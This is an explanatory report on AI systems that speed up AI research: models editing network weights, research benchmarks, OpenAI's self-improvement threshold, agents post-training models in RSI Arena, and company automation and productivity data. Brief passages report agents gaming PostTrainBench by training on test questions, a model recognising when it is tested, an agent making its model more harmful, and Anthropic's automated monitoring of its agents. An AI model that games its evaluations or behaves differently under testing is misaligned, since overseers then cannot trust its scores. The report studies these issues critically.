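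The revised search plan helped guide the next round, but the newly trained model did none of the research. The team has also run the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. The contest has no human entries at those sizes, so these runs show only that the process can finish at that scale, not how good the results are.

### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post on what they call weight-space programming, in which a language model directly reads and writes the weights of another network. The language model selects which weights to change and what values to write, without training the network.

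The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 0.8 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The small model often got stuck repeating itself. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, 85 of its first 96 test answers hit the 32,768-token length limit. Astra could examine and change the weights with Python code and run the small model on practice problems in up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a pattern that two of the model's layers wrote into its internal state, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

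The model solved 48.1% of the problems on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, up from 7.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. The share of mathematics answers that ran out of tokens fell from 93% to 33.1%. The team then tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself, and its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to abilities a model already has, but may not be able to create new abilities.

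Astra also wrote some networks from scratch. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a working note that re-examines the claims, describes a network of 20,486 weights that plays a version of the video game Breakout. Astra wrote the network in a single reply without running any code, and the network scored 517 points. A network of the same design, trained for 500 million steps with a standard reinforcement learning method, scored 25.

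It is less clear how well Astra understood the weights it changed. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may have come from search rather than understanding. That concern is reasonable for the Qwen edit, because Astra could test its changes, but it applies less to the Breakout network, which Astra couldn't test. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, thinks the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training included earlier human experiments of the same kind, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for such editing, supports part of this claim. In its tests, language models could write working control networks from scratch but still lacked the precision to repair or compress large language models without serious damage elsewhere.

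The Qwen result is also not self-improvement. The edited model was far smaller than Astra, and the experiment did not improve Astra.

### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues had language models edit their own weights in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint published on 16 November 2026. They used Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. It could run Python code up to 200 times and test itself up to 20 times, but the software blocked ordinary training.

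The 27-billion model's first successful session shows how such an edit comes about. Under a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, about 80% of its answers ran out of space, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The model compared its internal state on finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction along which the two differed. It tried to weaken this direction in the late layers, where the difference was largest, but its tests showed that this made the answers worse. It then made a much smaller change in layer 8, which its tests supported. The change has the form

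W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

where W is the matrix of weights through which part of the layer writes its output, and u is the direction, a list of numbers of length 1. The product uuᵀW is the part of that output which points along u, so the edit removes 5% of it and leaves the rest alone.

This edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, with eight answers to each problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The gain was small but passed the team's significance test (p = 0.038). The team then changed the procedure so that the software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model chose whether to submit it. In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points, and the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The best edit, which raised accuracy to 63.8%, increased one setting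 by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. The setting influences how quickly these layers discard earlier text, which may be why fewer answers ran out of tokens.

A gain of 6.6 points is very unlikely to be chance, even for the best of eight sessions, because the p-value was below 0.00001. The evidence that the model keeps getting better is much weaker. Fan and colleagues report that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains didn't build on one another. Three unrelated edits would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. To show that the process compounds, the team would have to start a session from an edited model and find that it gains more than the original does. They list this as future work.

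In another test, the researchers damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. The undamaged model had to repair it and was told only that some values were wrong. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in one matrix, and limited the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's accuracy on 200 new problems recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It would have reached 55.0% if the model had repaired only the matrix where it found the oversized weight. The repair also restored most of the copy's ability to answer questions about images, although the model had tested it only on text. The fault was conspicuous, and an engineer's script that looked for extreme values could also have found it.

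The smaller models all failed to improve themselves. The 2-billion model made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to their weights, which reduced their accuracy to zero. The 4-billion model eventually withdrew its edits, but the 9-billion model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This is plausible, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and all four models came from the same family. The 27-billion model also withdrew its edit under the same token limit as the others, and succeeded only with a shorter limit that allowed it more tests.

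The Rio Times' automated newsroom reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) that it had found no independent replication by 26 November. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every self-edited model before anyone uses it.

### Is any of this new?

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, objected in Live Science's article on self-building AI that improvement driven by feedback is decades old, and the history supports him. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), Schmidhuber, who designed the original Gödel machine, dates his first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement to his 1987 diploma thesis. He is describing his own priority, but he lists programs that modify their own learning methods from the early 1990s onwards. The idea goes back at least to a 1947 lecture in which Turing said that a machine could learn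 by altering its own instructions. Fan and colleagues open their paper with this remark but leave out the end of the sentence, "but this of course does not get us very far," which The Rio Times includes.

Bentley's objection holds for the loop itself. Most of these systems use the same loop as the evolutionary program that designed crawling robots in 2000, but the proposals have changed much more. The 2000 program made random changes, and Zoph and Le's controller chose from a fixed set of options. A language model can propose any edit it can write as code and use the record of earlier failures to decide what to try. This makes it practical to search through training code or an agent's own tools, where almost every random change would break the program. The loops have also moved from toy problems to commercial systems, as the small saving in Gemini's training shows.

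The objection is also a good reason not to treat feedback alone as a sign that AI has begun to build itself. In every case here, people set the goal and supplied the original evaluator. Only the Darwin Gödel Machine compared how well improved and unimproved versions made further improvements, and it did so with a fixed language model. Schmidhuber considers self-improving software practical now that computing is so cheap, but argues that full recursive self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve's circuit change come closest to that, but they alter chip designs that people still have to finish before factories can make the chips.

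## Tests of AI agents on AI research tasks

AlphaEvolve's developers picked problems that suited its method, so its successes don't show how good an AI is at research in general. Tests of research skill give every model the same task, and some compare the results with the work of skilled people. The tests differ in how much the agent decides for itself. In the narrowest tests, people set the goal and the scoring method, and the agent only looks for ways to raise its score. Broader tests let the agent choose the data and methods for training a model, or plan a whole research project. A few measure only judgement, the ability to tell which step is worth taking next.

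### Making training code faster

Anthropic runs the same test each time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

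At 52 times the speed, a one-hour run would finish in about 70 seconds. This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster, and the company warns against that reading. The gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data is easy to make much faster, but engineers have already tuned the code that trains a frontier model. For example, AlphaEvolve's better rule for one operation in Gemini's training shortened the whole run by only 1%.

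Anthropic therefore recommends comparing scores only within this task, either between models or with the human figure. By that comparison, Claude's score rose in less than a year from slightly below what a person achieves in a working day to far above it. However, the human figure doesn't show what a person would achieve in a month, and whether a person or a model scores higher can depend on the time allowed.

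METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, tested AI agents and 61 human experts on seven research engineering problems. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick gains and then stalled, while the experts kept improving. Those agents are long out of date, but the result shows that a comparison between agents and people can depend on how much time each is given.

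OpenAI has a similar test called NanoGPT, in which a model tries to shorten the training of a small language model. The small model starts from scratch and must reach a set prediction accuracy, so a better learning method can help as much as faster code. The article *2027*, in the newsletter therandomarchivist, reports results from OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. In short experiments on an H100 GPU, Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%.

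A cut of 42.87% makes training 1.75 times as fast, compared with Anthropic's 52 times, but these figures can't be used to rank the companies' models because the two companies start from different code. In a public contest on a similar task, people reduced the time to train a small model from 45 minutes to under three between 2024 and 2025. A 43% cut would be fairly easy starting from the 45-minute version, but a considerable achievement starting from the version that takes under three.

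### OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement

NanoGPT is one of five tests that OpenAI uses to judge how far a model could speed up AI research. The results help determine the model's rating under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous abilities. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The framework accepts as evidence either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

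The first models OpenAI assessed under this version, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High. More than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High too. The rating changed with GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's determination that Astra meets the High threshold and Sol does not. An Albanian news report, *Testet e pavarura*, gives the same ratings. OpenAI describes Astra as the first model at this level that it has released outside the company, so an internal model may have reached High earlier.

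The five tests, as the card describes them, are:

- Internal Research Debugging: the model reads the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to identify what went wrong.
- KernelGen 1P: it writes a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output.
- NanoGPT: it shortens the training of a small language model.
- PostTrainBench Lite: it improves a trained language model at a given task through further training, within a fixed budget of time and compute.
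- MLE-Bench Revised: it trains a model on competition data, and OpenAI ranks the model's predictions on new examples against reference solutions.

In each of these tests, OpenAI supplies the problem and a way to score the answer. But the threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers in their daily work, which includes deciding what to investigate, so OpenAI has to infer the rating from the scores and from what its staff have seen. thezvi argues that the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with experience from internal use. That seems fair, though outsiders can't examine that experience.

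The newsletter also points out that Astra and Sol score close together on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A general index can therefore miss differences in research skill that matter for this rating. Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so tests may predict its behaviour at work less well.

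Even if taken at face value, a High rating means only that the model is an excellent assistant to human researchers. A model that could build its successor without them would be closer to the Critical threshold.

### Turning a base model into an assistant

An agent that trains an assistant has to make many more decisions, such as which data to use, which training method to try and when to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol doing some of this work for Luna, a smaller model in the same family. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training settings, select GPUs and run the post-training script. Running a script is a much smaller task than inventing a method, and Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified the claim. OpenAI also rated Sol below High for self-improvement that July.

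In PostTrainBench, an independent benchmark, agents post-train small base models. Each run targets a single benchmark that the agent knows, so the agent can gain points by cheating, for example by training on the test questions. When the organisers detect cheating, they reset the run's score to that of the base model. In *To Train or To Game*, thinkingaides argues that PostTrainBench measures both whether agents can train models and how they behave under a narrow goal and imperfect checks.

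Researchers have also begun to train agents specifically for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several related benchmarks. In one, agents design, debug and run a reinforcement learning process within a fixed budget. In another, they can change only the training data for a fixed model. If developers train agents on such tasks, high scores on them may become weaker evidence of general research skill.

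In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a broader task and had people judge the results. They gave ten AI agents the same base model and told each to train the strongest model it could. The agents ran on models from ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, but not Anthropic. The researchers named no target benchmark in the instructions, to reduce the incentive to exploit one. They also banned training on test data, copying reference answers and using other agents' work.

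The agents started from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an Nvidia model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It had never been trained to end an answer, so every agent had to train it to stop. The agents had six days, from 29 September to 5 October 2026. Each had $300 for calls to its own model and 1,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for a little over five days. They shared a cluster of 64 GPUs and had to wait in queues, as researchers often do. Two agents joined about two days late.

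Nvidia had already turned the same base model into an assistant, Nvidia Instruct, which served as the reference. For each benchmark, Huang and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the base model and Nvidia Instruct an agent had closed:

g = 100 × (agent's model − base model) / (Nvidia Instruct − base model)

If the base model scores 20, Nvidia Instruct 60 and the agent's model 50, then g is 75. The team ran 20 benchmarks, 16 for ability and 4 for safety. Because a small gap would make the ratio erratic, the team calculated g only for the 12 ability benchmarks on which Nvidia Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points. It then took the median.

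All ten agents produced a working assistant. GPT-6 Astra trained the best one, with a median g of 76. The agents used similar methods. All trained their models on public collections of instructions and answers, and six then trained theirs to favour the better of two answers. The agents lost much of their time to memory errors, full storage and queues.

More computing power didn't reliably produce a better model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and used only 19 GPU-hours, but people rated the assistant it built above those built by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

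A g of 76 is easier to reach than it sounds. The base model didn't end its answers, so some of its low scores may have come from that rather than from missing knowledge. The team also ran Nvidia Instruct with its reasoning mode off, because the agents' models mostly answered without long reasoning. The agents started from an expensive pretrained model and data that other people had prepared. Still, no person chose the data or wrote the training code, whereas in Amazon's A-Evolve-Training every round began from a setup that people had built.

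### What people thought of the assistants

Huang and colleagues tested whether the assistants were pleasant to use through a blind comparison, held online and at COLM, a conference on language models. Each visitor asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The team discarded noisy votes, including those cast too quickly for the visitor to have read both answers, and excluded comparisons involving web search from the ratings. This left 795 votes in the first round.

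The team turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' strengths. On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them. Nvidia Instruct came first with 1,182 points, and the Astra-trained model had 1,161. With this 21-point lead, Nvidia Instruct should win about 53% of the votes between the two.

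People tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. The team therefore added the differences in length, headings, lists and bold text to the statistical model, and estimated ratings as if both answers had the same style. The two leading models then had almost equal ratings, 1,095 and 1,094. There are too few votes to tell which is better. Each of the 795 votes compared two of the eleven models, so each model has about 145 votes on average, and a rating based on that many is uncertain by very roughly 60 points either way. Many of the voters also build language models, so their tastes may differ from those of ordinary users.

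Benchmark progress and human ratings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. But the assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, ranked eighth of ten in the human ratings. On WildBench, a chat benchmark that an AI judge scores, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.95.

In a second stage, each agent received the votes and conversations involving its own model and had three more days to improve it. Developers do the same after a release, and this stage tests whether an agent can use feedback from users. Ratings from the two stages aren't directly comparable, because the scale sets the average model to 1,000 in each. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the gap between each model's rating and that of Nvidia Instruct, the only model in both stages.

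After adjustment for style, eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap. The median gain was 28 points, which would raise a model's expected share of votes from 50% to 54%. The DeepSeek agent improved most, from 207 points behind Nvidia Instruct to 35 behind, which corresponds to an increase from about 23% to 45% of the votes between them. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of the added length was presumably useful, since 61 tokens is only a few sentences, but no statistical correction can cleanly separate padding from a fuller answer. The correction is also uncertain because the estimated effect of length more than doubled between the two rounds.

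Without the adjustment, Nvidia Instruct remained clearly first. In an extra round of 65 comparisons with the Astra-trained model, it won 39 and lost 18. All ten agents received the votes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of human feedback from the effect of three more days of training. The agents used little more than half of their remaining GPU time, and benchmark scores barely changed.

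One agent, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, made its model markedly worse. The model lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs required. It also gave more help with harmful requests, and its score on StrongREJECT, a test of this, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Nobody had told the agents to consider safety. In the first stage, three of the ten assistants had already given more harmful help than the base model.

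RSI Arena shows that agents can carry out a complete round of post-training without a person choosing the steps. It doesn't compare them with a human team on the same budget, so it can't show that they do the work better or more cheaply. It also doesn't show a loop of self-improvement, because Nvidia did the pretraining and the assistants the agents trained were much smaller models that played no part in the agents' later work.

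### Reproducing research and doing new research

For some years, researchers have tested whether agents can repeat published work, which requires many of the same skills as original work but fewer decisions. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a paper and must run the code and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

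PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, is harder because the agent has to write the code from the paper alone. The best agent at that time earned 21% of the available marks on 20 machine learning papers. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates scored 41% in 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. OpenAI listed PaperBench among its self-improvement tests for GPT-5.2 but not among the five for GPT-6.2.

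In April 2026 Anthropic reported a project in which agents had to find a method themselves, rather than work from a published paper that already contains the idea, the method and the answer. The question was whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and a weak model can stand in for the people in an experiment.

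In such an experiment, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Researchers measure how much of the gap between the two a method recovers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half of the gap.

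Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined working time and used roughly $18,000 of compute. In the example, where the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, the humans would have raised the strong model to 64.6% and the agents to 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, and Anthropic reports that they designed every experiment.

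The agents had ten times as much working time as two people who each work a 40-hour week. This may not matter much in practice, since agents can work in parallel and cost about $22 an hour here. But more attempts give a team more chances to find something that works only on the models and data at hand, as in the searches where the winner's score overstates its quality. Anthropic reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious limitation for a safety method, because those are the models it would have to work on.

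The project was also less open than the term "open-ended" suggests, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Once a computer can repeatedly score answers to a research question, an agent can work on it much as Claude works on slow training code. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role people played, but turning a vague question into a reliable measurement can be a large part of research.

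Researchers also have to judge whether a result is convincing, including whether the experiment supports the claim and whether a simpler explanation could account for the result. A scoring method fixed in advance doesn't settle either question, so an agent that is excellent at raising scores might still be poor at recognising a convincing result.

### Can AI choose the next step?

Research judgement is hard to test because decisions are hard to mark as right or wrong. Anthropic tried to test it using records of sessions from January to March 2026 in which one of its researchers and Claude had investigated an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which also had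 the session's outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of the 129 such moments, and Mythos Preview beat the researcher in 64%. Anthropic also collected 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and in those the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

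Anthropic's choice of cases largely explains the difference between 64% and 20%. Suppose that a model and a researcher are equally good, and that the quality of each suggestion is an independent random draw from the same range. In cases where the researcher's suggestion fell in the lower half, it beats only a quarter of all suggestions on average, so the model wins 75% of the time. In cases from the upper half, the model wins 25% of the time. A model with slightly worse judgement than the researchers could therefore still score 64% on cases chosen because the researchers had done poorly.

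A similar calculation combines the two results. Let s be the share of decisions in which the researcher's move is strong. If the two sets of cases represent all decisions, the model should win this share of them:

0.64 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × s

The model wins more than half of all decisions only if researchers make a strong move less than about 32% of the time. If they do so half the time, the model wins 42% of decisions, and if they do so 80% of the time, it wins about 29%. The calculation is rough, because the 20% figure covers several models and many decisions are neither strong nor poor. But it suggests that in April 2026 the researchers still had better judgement overall than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison between people and models.

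The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same cases. The gain is about 17 of 129 cases, so its exact size is uncertain. Anthropic treats it as an early signal that models are getting better at such decisions.

The AI judge adds further uncertainty because both it and the contestant were versions of Claude, and earlier studies found that language models tend to rate their own writing higher than people do. The second set of cases suggests that the judge did not simply favour Claude, since it seldom preferred Claude's suggestions there.

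Hindsight is harder to rule out, because the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's proposal. This probably favoured the model in the first set, where the researcher's choice had failed, and the researcher in the second, where it had succeeded. A detour can also be a sensible decision that happened to lead nowhere. The match between WildBench and human votes shows that AI judges can rate chat replies accurately, but predicting the outcome of an experiment that nobody ran is much harder.

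A test can avoid such guesses by running the chosen experiments and measuring what they achieve. TasteVal, a benchmark of experimental judgement, includes such a measure. According to therandomarchivist, models' performance on its measure of experimental compute recently doubled about every three months. The estimated doubling time was 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the final quality reached within a fixed budget.

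If both trends held for a year, the first measure would grow 16-fold and the second by about 1.8 times. Diminishing returns may explain some of the difference, since late in a project even a large saving in compute often yields only a small gain in quality. AI judgement would therefore appear to improve very rapidly when measured by the compute needed to reach a known standard, but much more slowly when measured by the best result possible with a fixed compute budget.

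## Company records, staff surveys and productivity trials

Benchmarks test AI agents on prepared problems, but much of the work in an AI company is dealing with crashed jobs, vague requests and old code that needs repair. The companies keep records of this work, including the code their staff merge and the logs of the agents they run, and Anthropic and OpenAI published some of the totals in 2026. These records show that AI now does much of the routine work of AI development, but it is much harder to tell from them how much faster development has become.

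### Lines of code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added in May 2026 to the shared codebase its products and systems run on. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may understate Claude's share, because the company can't trace every line to its author and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary code-generating programs rather than people.

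Google says AI generates 75% of its new code. Such percentages can't be used to rank companies unless the companies count the same kinds of code in the same way.

Claude's 80% share also doesn't show by itself that people write less code than they used to, because the total has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If a fifth of that code wasn't Claude's, that fifth would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged per day in 2024. People probably do write less, since some of that fifth is generated or untraced code, and one employee reported writing none for about five months.

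Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

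Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code. Many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Reviewing Claude's code has become a bottleneck, so an automated reviewer now checks every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

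### Anthropic's automation index

Writing code is only one part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, which Anthropic calls "collaborates", people direct the AI closely, and at level 4, which it calls "leads", they mainly supervise it.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly another two-thirds of it. None of the work reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

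Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal documents, and Claude did the rating. This makes the index easy to update, but a model might overrate its own work. Anthropic could check for this by asking people to rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The documents may also lack information about work that leaves few written traces, such as a conversation in which two researchers decide to drop an idea.

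The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was, because the index counts only work in which AI's share has passed a threshold. For example, if a task counted as "led" once AI did 75% of it, and AI's share of every task rose from 70% in February to 80% in August, the index would rise from 0 to 100%.

Software does most of the supervision of AI agents at Anthropic. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

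### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The most widely quoted of these is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. OpenAI calculated this by adding up its agents' running time and counting every eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

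The figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. An hour an agent spends repeating a failing command counts as much as an hour it spends finding a serious bug. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every day of human work, a claim OpenAI didn't make.

Individual use also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

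OpenAI's records of completed tasks give more information about how independent the agents are. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The published figure doesn't distinguish between types of intervention, which could be a one-line clarification or a rescue from a serious mistake. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

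Anthropic's success rates look better than OpenAI's, but the two companies define success differently. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counted a session as a success only if Claude clearly completed the work without needing correction, as judged by another copy of Claude. A task that an agent finished after a correction could therefore count as a success at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

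OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's task list. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August, the agents were producing more of every type of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

That small share is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI measured it in tokens. A one-page plan can direct work that fills thousands of pages of code and logs, so planning would use few tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities is better evidence.

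OpenAI's researchers post fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone. Several teams saw fewer people come to their troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. These are some of the most convincing signs of change. They suggest that agents probably answer many of these questions, a conclusion that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the time saved.

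Among researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person also reached a record in August. But OpenAI had far more compute than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. The company expects overall progress to speed up less than these individual measures.

### What staff estimate

Companies can also ask their employees about uplift, the ratio of a person's output with AI to their output without it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, to try to exclude extra work they took on only because AI had made it easy.

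Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The comparison is also hard to make, because someone who has not written code by hand for months has to remember how long the work used to take or guess how long it would take now.

Later estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees judged that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic's models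 were improving at about twice their earlier pace.

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report that spring and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

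### METR's trials with developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that compared developers' estimates with measured times. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the Claude models of the time.

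Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but by the developers' later estimate it would have taken 48.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI companies in late 2026. The tools have improved greatly since the trial, many of the developers had little experience with Cursor, and people who know a large codebase well have less to gain from help. The 95% confidence interval was also wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured times is more relevant, because it shows that even skilled people who have just done the work can be wrong about whether AI helped them. Practice may narrow this gap, but Anthropic's polls had no measured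 times to check the answers against.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools later in 2025. In results published in February 2026, developers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part, and others withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it without AI. Suppose a developer spends half her working time on tasks that AI makes three times as fast, and the other half on tasks where it makes no difference. AI then cuts her total working time by a third, but the trial will show no gain if she withholds the tasks that AI speeds up.

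Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three agents running at the same time each take an hour on a task that would take a person an hour, the time per task shows no saving, even though the developer finishes three tasks in an hour instead of one. METR considers this kind of trial unreliable for these reasons, though it judges that the newer tools do speed developers up materially. It has been exploring other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

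### From more code to more finished work

Studies of output don't rely on people's sense of how fast they work. He and colleagues (2026) found that the number of developers' pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes) rose to 2.09 times the baseline. Pull requests are a closer measure of finished work than lines of code, but the count can also rise when developers split the same work into more requests.

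Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. A release also requires decisions, testing and coordination, so code can pile up before it reaches users. Each release might also contain more than before, which a count of releases would miss.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out the uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in code. He starts with a standard model from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

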